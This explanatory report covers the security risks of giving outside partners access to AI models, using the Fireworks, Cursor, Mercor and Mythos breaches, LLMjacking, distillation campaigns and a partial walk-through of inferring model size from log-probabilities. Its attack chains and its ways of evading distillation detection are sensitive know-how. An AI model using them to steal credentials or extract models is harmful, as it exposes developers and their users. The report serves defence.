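# Security risks of giving outside partners access to AI models and internal data

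## What access do AI developers give outside partners, and what can be lost?

An AI developer is an organisation that builds or operates an AI model. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta are the best known, but the term also covers smaller firms such as Cursor, which makes a programming tool and trains models on records of how people use it. Developers depend on many outside organisations to sell them training data, rent them computers, build products on their models, and provide specialist testing before a model's release. Each of these partners needs some access to the developer's models, data or systems. Most partners are smaller than the developer, and many are only a few years old, though a few, such as Amazon's cloud business, are very large.

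### Keys, tokens and scopes

The most common form of access is an API (application programming interface), a fixed set of requests that one program can send to another over the internet. The partner's program sends text to the developer's server, which runs the model and sends back a reply. The partner never receives the weights, the file of learned numbers that makes up the model.

Before running the model, the server checks who sent the request (authentication) and whether that sender is allowed to do what the request calls for (authorisation). For authentication, the program attaches a credential, a secret that the server accepts as proof of identity. The simplest credential is an API key, a long string of characters. According to *Authentication*, Anthropic's reference page for the API to its Claude models, the program sends the key with every request as a "bearer" token. Anyone who has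 a bearer token can use it. Anthropic therefore tells customers never to put a key in the code of a web page, where any visitor could read it, and offers a setting that accepts a key only from listed network addresses.

Authorisation depends on the key's scope, the set of actions and data that it permits. OpenAI has separate permissions for actions including querying models, reading files, uploading files and fine-tuning (training an existing model further on the customer's own examples). It accepts a request only if the key carries the required permission and the user behind it holds a role in that project that grants the same permission. In a post titled *Missing scopes*, a user of OpenAI's developer forum described restricting a key and getting an error that named the missing permission. The user could not find that permission in the menu, switched the key to "All", and the request went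 through. Many keys probably end up broader than their task requires through similar workarounds, and some start out that way, since OpenAI's *Assign API Key Permissions* lists full permissions as the default for a new key.

Keys also differ in how long they last. Anthropic lets the customer choose three hours, a day, a week, 30 days, a custom period or no expiry. An older type of Anthropic key belongs to a workspace (a compartment of the customer's account) and keeps working after its creator leaves. The newer types stop working when the person or service they belong to loses access.

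Instead of a lasting key, a partner can use a short-lived token (unrelated to the tokens of text that a model reads and writes). The partner's program proves its identity to a service that both sides trust, such as Google's cloud, and exchanges that proof for a token that, according to Anthropic's *Workload Identity Federation*, will "expire in minutes rather than never". A thief who copies the token therefore has little time to use it. But Anthropic concedes that if the partner keeps a permanent password for the identity service, someone who steals that password can keep requesting new tokens.

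### Five kinds of partner

Application builders put a developer's model inside their own product and typically hold only an API key. A thief who steals the key can run up charges on the builder's account. Greig (2026), in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*, reports that Google's incident responders found fraudulent charges of more than $100,000 in a single day at some victims of LLMjacking, the theft of access to paid language models for use or resale. A breach of the builder can also expose whatever its users typed. Anyone with a key to a capable model can collect its answers in bulk, and a rival can use them to train a model with some of the same abilities. Access can also come through a reseller such as AWS, Amazon's cloud business, which sells access to Claude with keys issued in its own console. Keys from Anthropic's console do not work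 there, so part of the record of who can reach the model sits outside Anthropic.

Hosting and inference firms run models on their machines for other companies (inference means running a model after it has been trained). Prompts and replies pass through their systems, and customers often store data with them too. Fireworks AI, a Californian firm founded in 2022 with more than 10,000 customers, held several kinds of data. The workplace-software company Notion used it to classify how customers were using AI and to serve open-weight models, whose weights anyone may download. Fireworks had two breaches in October 2026, and *Fireworks AI Breach Exposes Notion AI Chat Transcripts* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reports that the exposed data included some chats with Notion's AI. Uber had built a cloud environment for Fireworks to work in, and *Fireworks AI Breach* (David, 2026) reports that an attacker used Fireworks'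 valid credentials to read driver's licence data there.

Cursor had given Fireworks a key to a shared storage area that held traces. A trace is a stored record of an AI agent's session, including the files, commands and text the agent saw. Cursor reported in *An update on our recent security incident* (November 2026) that a small number of the traces contained credentials nobody had removed. These credentials affected fewer than 0.01% of customers, but they let the attacker gain further access.

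The main asset exposed to data and labelling suppliers is knowledge of how a developer trains its models. These firms recruit people to write and grade the examples a model learns from, so they need the developer's instructions on which data to choose, how to label it and what counts as a good answer. Mercor, founded in 2023, has recruited engineers, lawyers and doctors for Meta, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Attackers who breached Mercor in March 2026 took personal data, but its clients worried more about their training methods. The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) points out that a competitor can copy a dataset more easily than the method behind it. How much information about training methods left Mercor has not been publicly established. Meta considered the possible loss serious enough to stop its projects with the firm, while OpenAI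 investigated and continued its projects.

Evaluators test a model for dangerous abilities or check a developer's claims about safety. Some hold elevated access, meaning more than an ordinary customer gets. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, list what this can include:

- a "helpful-only" version of the model, which does not refuse harmful requests;
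- log-probabilities, the scores that the model assigns to possible next fragments of text, from which an evaluator may be able to work out the model's size and design;
- the ability to fine-tune the model;
- details of the safety classifiers, the separate filters that block dangerous questions and answers.

A leak of the last item could give an attacker a guide to the gaps in the filters. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, want auditors to see still more, including training processes, governance records and the way a company allocates its computing power. At present evaluators often get much less than this, sometimes only the model's outputs and a few days to study them, and Charnock and colleagues consider a leak unlikely. (How much an evaluator can safely hold is a question of access levels, taken up later.)

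Unlike most application builders, an evaluator or data supplier may serve several rival developers. Ofonagoro (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Meta AI Breaches Shared the Same Testing Vendor*, reported that one testing company was involved in incidents at all three developers. Charnock and colleagues note that evaluators can unintentionally carry know-how from one client to the next. The same must be true of labelling firms, and their client lists change. The Information's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows* cites two people who expect Mercor to seek Chinese model developers as clients.

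Suppliers of ordinary business software provide the developer's help desk, email and code hosting, so they hold accounts and records from inside its business. They are easy to forget because they have nothing to do with AI. According to Cursor, the attacker started from the credentials in the traces and got into some of the online tools its staff used, finding archived source code, customer support data, emails and summaries of some users' sessions with the coding agent. The tools also held credentials that users had sent to the support team.

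A supplier may hold a developer's data while the developer runs the supplier's software, which can generally read the secrets on the machine where it runs. Mercor was attacked through software it ran. It was one of thousands of companies affected when attackers published malicious versions of LiteLLM, a free library that connects applications to AI services. These versions collected API keys and cloud credentials from the computers that loaded them. A developer that sends its guidelines to a labelling firm, and also installs the firm's program so its own staff can review the labels, could therefore lose data through either the firm or the program, but an inventory of the data it has shared would cover only the first risk.

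### One key, followed outwards

An invented example helps clarify four terms that the field uses loosely. A developer, Alder, issues a key to Brook, a twelve-person company that builds a tool for reading contracts. The key lets Brook query Alder's models and read a shared folder of sample sessions. Brook keeps the key on its server. Whenever the tool crashes, the server sends an error report to Cove, a company that stores such reports. By mistake, the report includes the key.

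Cove is a fourth party, meaning that it supplies Alder's partner but has no contract with Alder. Alder may never have heard of it. Real fourth parties are just as obscure. Greig reports that the second breach at Fireworks began at an outside cloud provider that hosted the firm's development machines, and some of Fireworks' customers lost data as well.

The glossary of NIST, the US standards institute, defines a system's *attack surface* as, roughly, the set of places where an outsider can try to get into the system, affect it or draw data out of it. Before Alder granted access, its attack surface consisted of its own servers, staff and software. If we count everything that holds Alder's data or credentials, it now also includes Brook's server, the laptops of the people who manage that server, and Cove's store of error reports. Researchers have turned the idea into a formal metric, which matters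 for estimating the risk of adding a partner.

Suppose a thief copies the key from Cove. The blast radius is everything the thief can then reach, including anything they can unlock with credentials they find along the way. The key opens the models and the shared folder. One of the sample sessions in the folder contains a password to Alder's help desk, and customers have pasted their own passwords into messages to the help desk. The blast radius therefore includes the help desk and whatever the customers' passwords unlock, even though nobody at Alder decided to give Brook access to the help desk and it is outside the key's stated scope.

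Exposure is the expected loss from the grant, calculated as the chance that someone abuses it multiplied by the loss that follows. As a hypothetical example, if Alder puts the chance at 2% a year and the loss at $5 million, the exposure is 0.02 × $5,000,000 = $100,000 a year. If Alder then removes the folder from the key's scope, a thief could still run up a bill of, say, $200,000 before anyone noticed, but the exposure falls to $4,000 a year, even though Brook is no more secure than it was. In practice, the chance of abuse is harder to know than the loss, but Alder has at least some control over the loss.

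### Attacked, careless or dishonest

Access can go wrong at a partner in three ways, and a defence that works against one may do nothing about another.

The partner may itself be the victim of an attack. Fireworks attributed its first October breach to a well-known criminal group seeking money, which stole account information and secrets. Requests made with a stolen key look like the partner's own, so the developer has to watch for signs such as an unfamiliar network address or an unusual volume of requests, and then revoke the key, which disables it before it expires. Detection can fail; according to David, Uber's alerts never fired.

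A partner may also carelessly leave keys or data exposed before any intruder is involved. Infosecurity Magazine's *Cursor Extension Flaw Exposes Developer API Keys* reports a flaw that LayerX, a security company, found in spring 2026. Cursor stored users' API keys where any installed extension (a small add-on, often written by a stranger) could read them. LayerX rated the flaw's severity 8.2 on the usual ten-point scale. Cursor reportedly answered that users must decide for themselves which software to trust. That is partly fair, since a malicious extension can do damage in many programs, but it does little to reassure whoever issued the key. Monitoring for odd behaviour doesn't help here, because storing a key insecurely doesn't produce any. Developers can reduce the risk by issuing keys that expire soon and permit little, and by sending partners less data. Partners are not the only ones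 who are careless, as the credentials in Cursor's own traces show.

The hardest case is abuse by the partner or one of its staff, because the person has a right to log in. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at finding security flaws that the company offered it to only about 40 to 50 organisations. Bloomberg reported that a handful of people in a private online forum were using it the same day. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026) adds that one of them worked for a contractor that evaluates Anthropic's models, and that the group used this person's credentials to get in. The report relies on a single unnamed source, but that source supplied screenshots and a live demonstration. Anthropic said it was investigating and had seen no sign of activity beyond the contractor's environment.

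A password check cannot catch an insider like this. Limiting what each person can access, recording what each one does, and having a contract with consequences can help. The number of people with access also matters. David Lindner, a security executive interviewed in *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), estimated that thousands of people probably had access through the few dozen approved organisations.

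The three cases can also combine. The forum group had the contractor's credentials but still had to guess where to find Mythos. It guessed correctly, reportedly with the help of details about Anthropic's past practices that other hackers had taken from Mercor a few weeks before.

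## How does a breach at a partner reach the developer?

An attacker who breaches a partner can find a credential there, use it to open something that belongs to the developer, and find another credential inside. In autumn 2026, for example, an attacker got from the hosting firm Fireworks AI to Cursor, which makes a programming tool, and from there to the computers of some Cursor users. In spring 2026, a breach at the data supplier Mercor reportedly helped a group of outsiders find Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic had restricted to a few dozen organisations.

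### From Fireworks to Cursor's users

On 6 October 2026 Fireworks discovered that somebody was misusing its internal credentials. According to David, who summarises the firm's bulletins, the intruder had used them to read environment variables in the evaluation jobs of a limited number of customers. An environment variable is a named setting that a program reads when it runs, and programmers often keep keys there to avoid writing them into the code. These variables included API keys and tokens that customers had stored with Fireworks, so the intruder could use Fireworks' credentials to obtain those of its customers. Fireworks has not explained how it lost the internal credentials.

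At first Fireworks reported no evidence that the intruder had reached customers' models or datasets. On 9 November, after bringing in investigators from the security firm Palo Alto Networks, it reported that the intruder had reached datasets and incomplete model weights in some accounts. By then there had been a second intrusion. The outside cloud provider that hosted Fireworks' development machines had a security incident on 23 October, and a day later an intruder reached those machines through the provider and ran an unauthorised program on them. Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026) cites an unnamed person who said tens of thousands of files were involved, some containing customer data. Fireworks has linked a criminal group to the first intrusion but has not named anyone for the second.

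One of the two intrusions exposed the key that Cursor had issued to Fireworks, but Cursor does not specify which. Either could have, because the first exposed keys that customers had stored and the second exposed development machines. If it was the first, the key may have kept working for some time after Fireworks knew that customers' secrets had been exposed, which matters for judging how Fireworks handled the breach.

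Cursor had limited this key to read-only access to one bucket (a storage folder in the cloud), so its holder could not change or delete anything. The traces in the bucket were mostly from 2025, and all came from sessions without Privacy Mode, so Cursor was allowed to use them for training. But an intruder needs only read permission to copy a password, and a password typed in 2025 may still work a year later. Whoever approved the arrangement probably assumed that a partner who could only read old records could do little damage.

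Cursor estimates that traces leaked for fewer than 0.05% of users and API credentials for fewer than 0.01% of customers. It gives no totals, and a customer may be a company with many users, so these figures don't show how many traces held a secret. The percentages help a customer judge how likely it is that their own data leaked, but they are a poor guide to how far the attacker could go, because one working credential may be enough to continue the attack.

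The attacker used the credentials to get into some of the online business tools that Cursor's staff used. Cursor's account does not explain how credentials from coding sessions gave access to the company's own tools. Cursor's staff may also use the product, and some of the traces may have been theirs. Either way, Cursor had handled the traces as training data even though a few of them also contained working logins.

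Besides the support messages and emails, the tools held usage statistics, contact details and archived source code that was not part of Cursor's running product. Nobody could have altered a Cursor product with the usage statistics or old code alone, but the attacker also took a credential from Cursor's internal systems that could write to the store behind its extension marketplace. This credential meant that the attacker, who had started with permission to read one folder, could distribute software to Cursor's users.

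Those users find extensions in the marketplace, many of them made by other companies. The marketplace draws on a public registry called Open VSX and stores copies in a cache so it can deliver them quickly. On 29 October the attacker put altered copies of Anthropic's Claude Code extension directly into the cache. Open VSX never held the altered version, and Anthropic had not published it, so an inspection of either would have found nothing wrong. The marketplace relied on cached copies matching the originals, and apparently no check caught the difference before the files went out.

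According to Cursor's *Security notice*, the altered extension was available from about 2:27 a.m. to 1:35 p.m. Pacific time, roughly 11 hours, and reached at most 5,000 users. It collected details about the computer and tried to install a back door that would let the attacker return. On most machines the back door would not have worked, because the code contained errors and the extension lacked the administrator rights it needed. The number of computers the attacker could control was therefore probably far below 5,000. The extension still sent the details it collected to the attacker's server and left behind files that kept running after a user uninstalled it. The hosting company later took that server offline at Cursor's request.

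Cursor's numbered account of the incident lists the discovery of the intrusion and the deactivation of Fireworks' key before the publication of the altered extension. If the list is chronological, disabling the stolen key did not stop the attacker, who by then held other credentials that Cursor had not yet found and replaced. Cursor last saw the attacker active on 1 November, when it blocked an attempt.

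Cursor ships its own application and updates from a separate code-hosting system, which the attacker never entered. The attack also didn't leak any release signing keys, the secrets a company uses to mark an update as genuine. The damage could have been much worse with access to both, because an attacker could have sent malicious code to all of Cursor's users as an official update.

Malware went out under Anthropic's name because of a key that one company had given to another, even though nobody had broken into Anthropic and its product had no flaw. Anthropic could not have revoked the key and did not control the cache.

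### What Uber and Notion lost through the same partner

At least two of Fireworks' other customers lost data as well.

| Customer | Data exposed | When the customer learned of it | Reported extent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uber | Drivers' personal and licence details | 9 October, from Fireworks | More than 149,000 people |
| Cursor | Agent traces, then internal business data | Its own monitoring raised the alarm; no date published | Traces of under 0.05% of users |
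| Notion | Transcripts of chats with Notion's AI | 2 November (test data only), then 6 November (possible customer data) | Under 1% of workspaces |

The intruder read Uber's data on 7 October, a day after Fireworks had found the misuse and started to contain it. Fireworks told Uber on 9 October, and Uber cut the connection. Even a warning on the day of discovery would have given Uber only hours to act, so Uber's best protection would have been to give Fireworks access to less data. Stan (2026) points out in *Uber drivers' licence data stolen in Fireworks AI hack* that it remains unclear why Fireworks had access to the data at all.

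Sources also differ on where the data was stored. David describes a cloud environment that Uber had built for Fireworks, while Bureau of AI's *Hackers stole data on thousands of Uber drivers* (2026), summarising Uber's legal notices, refers to Uber's account with the provider. The difference affects responsibility, because Uber would normally have set the permissions and kept the logs in its own environment, but would have depended more on Fireworks for both if the data was in an account there.

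Notion learned the extent of the breach in stages. According to Notion's *Fireworks AI incident* (2026), Fireworks first reported the theft of a small dataset, which turned out to be artificial test data. Notion disconnected its systems by the next morning and on 4 November deleted everything it had stored at Fireworks. This was a sensible precaution, but it could not remove copies that had already been stolen. Two days later Fireworks warned that customer data might be involved, and on 8 November it confirmed which data the intruders had accessed. For the vast majority of affected workspaces, the chat transcripts had no label showing who wrote them and did not include the results of the AI's calls to other tools. The text of a chat can still contain names or passwords, though, and Notion advised affected customers to replace any credentials they had pasted in.

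Several of the first reports in this affair were too low. Fireworks initially had no evidence of access to datasets. Cursor's first notice named one altered version of the extension, and its later account named two. For Uber, Stan added up 7,870 people from notices in three states, and two days later *Hackers Take Uber Data For A Ride, Stealing Nearly 150,000 Driver Licenses* (Lilly, 2026) reported a total about nineteen times as high. Investigators find more as they go, and the early Uber count was openly incomplete, so the low reports don't necessarily mean that anyone hid anything. Still, a developer should not treat a partner's first notice as an upper limit on the loss.

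All three companies trace their losses to Fireworks, and the dates are compatible with a single intrusion. However, as David notes, no public statement confirms that one intrusion caused all three losses, and Fireworks itself has described two.

### From LiteLLM to Claude Mythos Preview

The spring attack chain began with LiteLLM, the library through which attackers reached Mercor in March 2026. LiteLLM needs API keys to work, so a tampered version can easily access them. As with the Claude Code extension seven months later, the victims assumed the usual people had written the code because it had a familiar name and came from the usual source.

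Mercor has acknowledged that the LiteLLM attack affected it. It is much less clear whether its clients' training methods leaked. Meta stopped its projects with Mercor, according to press reports, but a company might do that because it has found a leak or because it cannot rule one out.

The next step, from Mercor to Mythos, depends on Bloomberg's reporting that the forum group used details from Mercor about Anthropic's earlier models to guess where Mythos was. If this is right, the contractor's credentials could already open Mythos, or at least did not prevent access to it, and the group lacked only the address. Anthropic would then have been relying, perhaps without deciding to, on outsiders not knowing where the model was.

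Anthropic confirmed little more than that it was investigating, and the rest comes from Bloomberg's one unnamed source. The source's live demonstration is fairly strong evidence that the group could use the model, but weak evidence of how they had found it. The source's account is the only evidence of what part Mercor's data played.

If the source was wrong about Mercor, the chain is shorter, with only a contractor's login and a lucky guess, but Anthropic's problem is about as serious. If the source was right, the case is harder to defend against than Cursor's. Different groups reportedly broke into Mercor and found Mythos. An estimate of the blast radius of the contractor's login would have left out Mercor, because the login gave no access there. An estimate for Mercor's stolen credentials would have left out Mythos for the same reason.

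### Why attackers want this access

Stolen access to a language model is easier to sell than stolen customer records, for which a thief has to find a buyer or someone to extort. Many people want to use a good model cheaply, and the owner of the account pays the bill. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026), published on 2 November, describes underground markets for such access and draws on break-ins that Google's incident-response firm Mandiant had investigated that year. The Hacker News' *Google Warns LLMjacking Attacks Are Costing Some Enterprises Up to $1 Million* (2026) reports that fraudulent charges reached as much as $1 million in total at some organisations before they revoked the access. According to Google, a large bill can appear within hours, whereas costs build up slowly in cryptojacking, in which thieves use a victim's computers to produce cryptocurrency.

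In the mildest cases, people get a company's customer-service chatbot to do unrelated work, such as writing code. In the serious cases, attackers use a valid key or a model server that its owner has left open to the internet. Google's investigators found that intruders most often got in with stolen or exposed cloud credentials, including session tokens, which a service issues after a user logs in. One group, which Google calls UNC6993, used a fake application portal to persuade users to hand over a live token from the real service. The token proved that the user had already logged in, so the group didn't need the password or the second check, such as a code sent to a phone.

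Once inside, these groups act in ways that resemble what happened at Cursor. The Hacker News reports that they search code repositories, access logs and databases for further credentials, including those for other cloud systems. Someone looking for credentials has a reason to open anything that might contain them, which may be why a breach that Fireworks blames on a group selling model access involved drivers' licences. The work is also becoming more specialised. Greig reports that some groups concentrate on breaking in, then hand over to others who resell the access. Someone who breaks into a small partner therefore doesn't need a plan for using the developer's model, or even much interest in it.

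Resale does not fully explain the Fireworks chain, because the altered extension did not directly give the attacker access to models. Cursor has not named the attacker or suggested a motive. Programmers' computers often hold API keys, so the attacker may have altered the extension to collect more of them, but that is a guess.

A breach at OpenCode, which makes a widely used coding agent, points to another reason for stealing keys. *OpenCode Breach Could Affect OpenAI, Anthropic and Google* (Poireault, 2026) describes the company's Console service, which lets a team share access to several developers' models. The team saves its API keys in Console once, and Console attaches the right key to each request, so members never see the keys. This is safer in one respect, because fewer people can leak a key, but it also puts many teams' keys in one place.

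On 16 October, someone got into an old system that OpenCode was shutting down, and the keys stored there may have leaked. OpenCode said that the incident affected 1.4% of Console users, all of whom had linked outside providers, and notified Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. It called the incident "related to a large-scale distillation attack". Distillation, the training of one model on another's outputs, requires a great many answers. OpenCode has not explained the connection, but the attackers most likely wanted other people's keys to collect those answers. Stolen keys would spread the cost and the suspicion across many valid accounts, and the queries would seem to the developer to come from ordinary paying customers.

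### What the two chains have in common

In both chains, the intruders mainly logged in with working credentials, although someone first had to tamper with LiteLLM, and the first break-in at Fireworks is unexplained. This helps explain why detection was so uneven. Cursor's monitoring detected the intruder only after data had been taken, and Uber's raised no alarm. Restricting the key to the partner's own network might have stopped the Cursor chain at its first link, and removing the secrets from the traces might have stopped it at its second. Later sections discuss both measures.

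The credentials came from places that were not meant to store them. Cursor's users sent some to the support team in messages, and others got into the traces because a coding agent records the data it processes. A company can secure its official password store and still have hundreds of copies elsewhere. Old systems and files are also a risk, because companies tend to pay less attention to them once they are out of use, and a key left in one works until somebody revokes it. The traces at Cursor were mostly a year old, part of the source code was in an archive, and OpenCode was about to switch off its old system.

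Many of the leaks would also have looked minor to anyone who assessed them one at a time. A short calculation shows why that is misleading for a large store of records. Suppose that only one trace in 10,000 contains a working credential. A reviewer who opens a hundred traces will almost certainly find nothing, and may reasonably call them safe. If the bucket holds 20,000 traces, and secrets turn up in them independently of one another, the chance that it contains at least one working credential is

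1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^20,000 ≈ 0.86,

or 86%. An attacker can search all 20,000 automatically and needs only one. These numbers are invented, and real secrets tend to cluster in the sessions of careless users, which would lower the chance somewhat. Even so, the sensitivity of a typical record says little about the sensitivity of the whole collection.

The Mythos case is harder to quantify because the risk came from combining information and access held by different parties. If Bloomberg's source is right, a record of how Anthropic had set up its earlier models was of little use to most people who saw it, but valuable to a group that happened to have a contractor's login. Neither Mercor nor the contractor could have discovered this by reviewing its own data.

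## What can be taken through the API without breaking in?

In both chains, the attackers used credentials to reach files and further credentials. A key that only lets its holder send questions to a model can still seriously harm the developer. A rival can train a model on the answers, which sometimes also reveal how the developer built its own model. Both partners and people with stolen keys can collect these answers.

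### Distillation

Developers routinely make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models by distillation, which means training one model (the student) on the answers of a stronger one (the teacher). To distil a developer's model, an outsider needs an API key, a list of prompts and money for the queries.

AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), which carries a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, describes a small case from 2024. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, translated them with a cheaper OpenAI model and assembled 10,750 training examples in two languages, which they used to further train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the appeal is that the answer to one expensive query can be used repeatedly. Revoking the API key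 later does not affect answers already saved.

A model's answers are more useful for training another model when they include its reasoning. If the answer to a maths problem shows the working, the student model can imitate each step instead of having to work out the steps from the solution alone. *Watermark Basins* (2026), a paper on detecting distilled models, calls this "dense supervision". Many developers now hide their models' reasoning to limit such copying, but a customer can still try to get the model to write some out.

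The number of answers a collector needs depends on the aim. According to *DistillGuard* (2026), which evaluates defences against distillation, a few thousand queries costing tens of dollars can be enough to replicate a model's capabilities. That is plausible for a narrow skill but not for everything a leading model can do. In *How distillation is used today*, Nathan Lambert, who worked on the open model Olmo 3, puts typical collections at around a million prompts with good answers.

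In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of collecting over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts (*Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, 2026). In June, it made a larger accusation against Alibaba in a letter (AsiaOne, *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*, 2026). The American policy group SCSP reported in October that the Alibaba campaign involved over 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June (*China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*).

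| Company | Exchanges counted by Anthropic | What the company allegedly wanted |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grades for other answers, harmless replies to politically sensitive questions |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Agents' reasoning and tool use, coding, computer use, vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Agents' coding and tool use |
| Alibaba | Over 28.8 million | Agents' reasoning, software engineering, long tasks |

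These companies allegedly wanted more than finished answers. DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against a list of criteria. A developer can use such grades as rewards in reinforcement learning, which trains a model by trial and error. DeepSeek also gave Claude completed answers and had it write out the reasoning that might have led to them. Anthropic caught MiniMax while its campaign was still running. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

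### Why it resembles normal use

Anthropic gives an example of the kind of prompt it saw, in which the user tells Claude to act as an expert data analyst and support its conclusions with complete reasoning. Many honest customers send similar prompts, so the pattern appears only when tens of thousands of variations arrive from hundreds of accounts, all aimed at the same narrow ability. *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (2026) treats detection as traffic monitoring, because a signal too weak to notice in one query can build up over many.

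Spreading the queries over many accounts weakens the signal again. Dividing the Alibaba figures gives about 1,150 exchanges per account over 45 days, or roughly 26 a day, which a busy programmer could easily exceed. The average may hide large differences between accounts, and Moonshot reportedly used only hundreds of accounts for its 3.4 million exchanges, so each of those must have been much busier. Still, a cap on each key's traffic would have missed many accounts running at the Alibaba average. (The design of such caps comes later.)

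Some of the traffic also passes through companies that resell access to Claude without permission. These companies run large networks of accounts, and Anthropic found one network with more than 20,000 accounts at once. The network mixed distillation traffic with requests from unrelated customers, and whenever Anthropic banned an account, another replaced it. Anthropic linked accounts to one another through evidence such as shared payment methods and synchronised timing, and to particular companies through network addresses and request metadata.

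Fraudulent users can get access through a developer's partner programmes. Anthropic has tightened its checks on accounts for education, security research and start-ups, which it describes as the routes people most often exploited to set up fraudulent accounts. Through these programmes, a developer gives access to small outside organisations that it knows little about. Stolen partner keys, which may have been the aim of the OpenCode breach, would make a collector even harder to detect, because the partner's normal traffic would continue alongside the collector's queries.

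Developers can also try to make the answers less useful for training. US security agencies recommend subtly altering the replies to suspected distillers. According to *DistillGuard*, however, defences that work on the output are generally insufficient. Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026), in *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?*, show that whether a defence counts as effective can depend on the attacker the tester assumes. The paper describes attackers by how many queries they can make, how much other data they have and how they use the API. Antidistillation sampling, which changes a model's output so that other models learn less from it, counted as effective under some of these assumptions but not others. A developer that buys such a defence should therefore check which attacker its tests assumed.

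### How much of the rivals' progress does distillation explain?

In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (September 2026), the NSA, CISA and FBI accused six companies of distilling American models: the four in the table, plus StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies called distillation the "core" of these companies' development strategy and wrote that the Chinese government was probably aware of it.

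China's commerce ministry called the allegations groundless and threatened countermeasures if Washington acted on them. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026) reports that the ministry described distillation as a neutral technique that American companies also use, and accused Washington of a double standard. This general defence of distillation doesn't answer the agencies' complaint. They had already conceded that distillation is a legitimate technique, and objected to its use against restricted models through proxies that hide where requests come from.

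There is fairly good evidence that some large-scale collection took place. Anthropic traced accounts to specific researchers at DeepSeek and matched the MiniMax campaign to that company's public product plans, although outsiders cannot check its records. Some details in the agencies' advisory are weaker. The agencies date DeepSeek's collection for its R1 and V3 models to between late 2024 and mid-2025, but they list Claude Sonnet 4.5 as a source, and it came out in September 2025, eight months after R1. Later updates to V3 could explain its inclusion, but the stated dates would still be wrong.

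A similar dispute concerns Moonshot's Kimi K3. The agencies wrote that Moonshot had used significant amounts of data from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to train K3, but Lambert thinks Fable 5 likely had no impact, given the release dates. Shen (2026) reported in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* that researchers objected in July that there was no evidence for the distillation claims US officials had already made about K3.

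Even if every count is right, it is unclear how much the answers helped. Lambert roughly estimates the amount of data in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, a response to Anthropic's February accusation. If each exchange contained 10,000 to 25,000 tokens (fragments of text), Moonshot and MiniMax together collected about 150 to 400 billion tokens. Olmo 3's comparable set of training answers had 20 billion. Lambert concludes that the data Moonshot and MiniMax collected could meaningfully improve a model, but considers DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges negligible.

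Lambert nevertheless doubts that distillation is a crucial factor, mainly because developers now put much of their effort into reinforcement learning after the student model has learned from the collected answers. In reinforcement learning, a model improves through its own attempts, which another model's answers cannot replace. The strongest teacher also doesn't always produce the best student. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) similarly argues that distillation gives a model an efficient start in reasoning but is far from the main driver of Chinese progress, which would continue without it.

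The American official quoted in Reuters' review disagrees and says distillation is the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms and data. tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, find it plausible that distillation has a significant influence and think it deserves attention partly because it is relatively fixable.

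Benchmark scores can't show how much distillation has helped to close the gap. SCSP estimates from a chart by the research group Epoch AI that the American lead on a combined index fell from about 26 points in September 2023 to 3 in January 2025, then rose to 9 by November 2025. The lead grew during months when, according to the agencies, several of the campaigns were under way. This counts against the idea that distillation alone closes the gap, though the lead might have grown faster without it. A proper test would train the same model with and without the collected answers, which only the accused companies can do.

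The sceptics' case is stronger on overall progress than on particular skills. Lambert expects distillation to help most when a developer moves into a new area where the teacher model is far ahead, such as the research-level physics problems on which American models lead. Once many models are good at something, the developer can copy it from any of them. If that is right, the teacher model's owner has most to lose from answers given to partners before a release, when rivals can't yet copy the new ability from any other model.

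### What token probabilities add

To choose each token, a language model gives a score, called a logit, to every token in its vocabulary, converts the scores into probabilities, and picks one. The text a customer receives contains only the chosen tokens. Some APIs also return log-probabilities, which are the logarithms of the probabilities, for the few most likely tokens. Programmers use log-probabilities to judge how confident a model is, but a large collection of them can also reveal the size of part of the model.

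Just before the scores, the model represents the prompt as a list of numbers. The length of this list is the hidden dimension, *h*. The last layer multiplies the list by a fixed matrix, **W**, to get one score for each of the *l* tokens in the vocabulary:

scores = **W** × hidden state

The vocabulary is much larger than the hidden dimension, *h*. GPT-4's vocabulary had about 100,000 tokens, while the hidden dimension of Meta's older open models was between 4,096 and 8,192. Each list has one score per token, but the model computes it from only *h* numbers that vary from prompt to prompt, so the lists all lie in a space of at most *h* dimensions.

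A toy model with a vocabulary of four tokens and a hidden dimension of two shows how this gives the size away. Suppose that somebody who knows nothing about the inside of the model sends it four prompts and records the scores:

| Prompt | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| B | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| C | 2 | −1 | 1 | 5 |
| D | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

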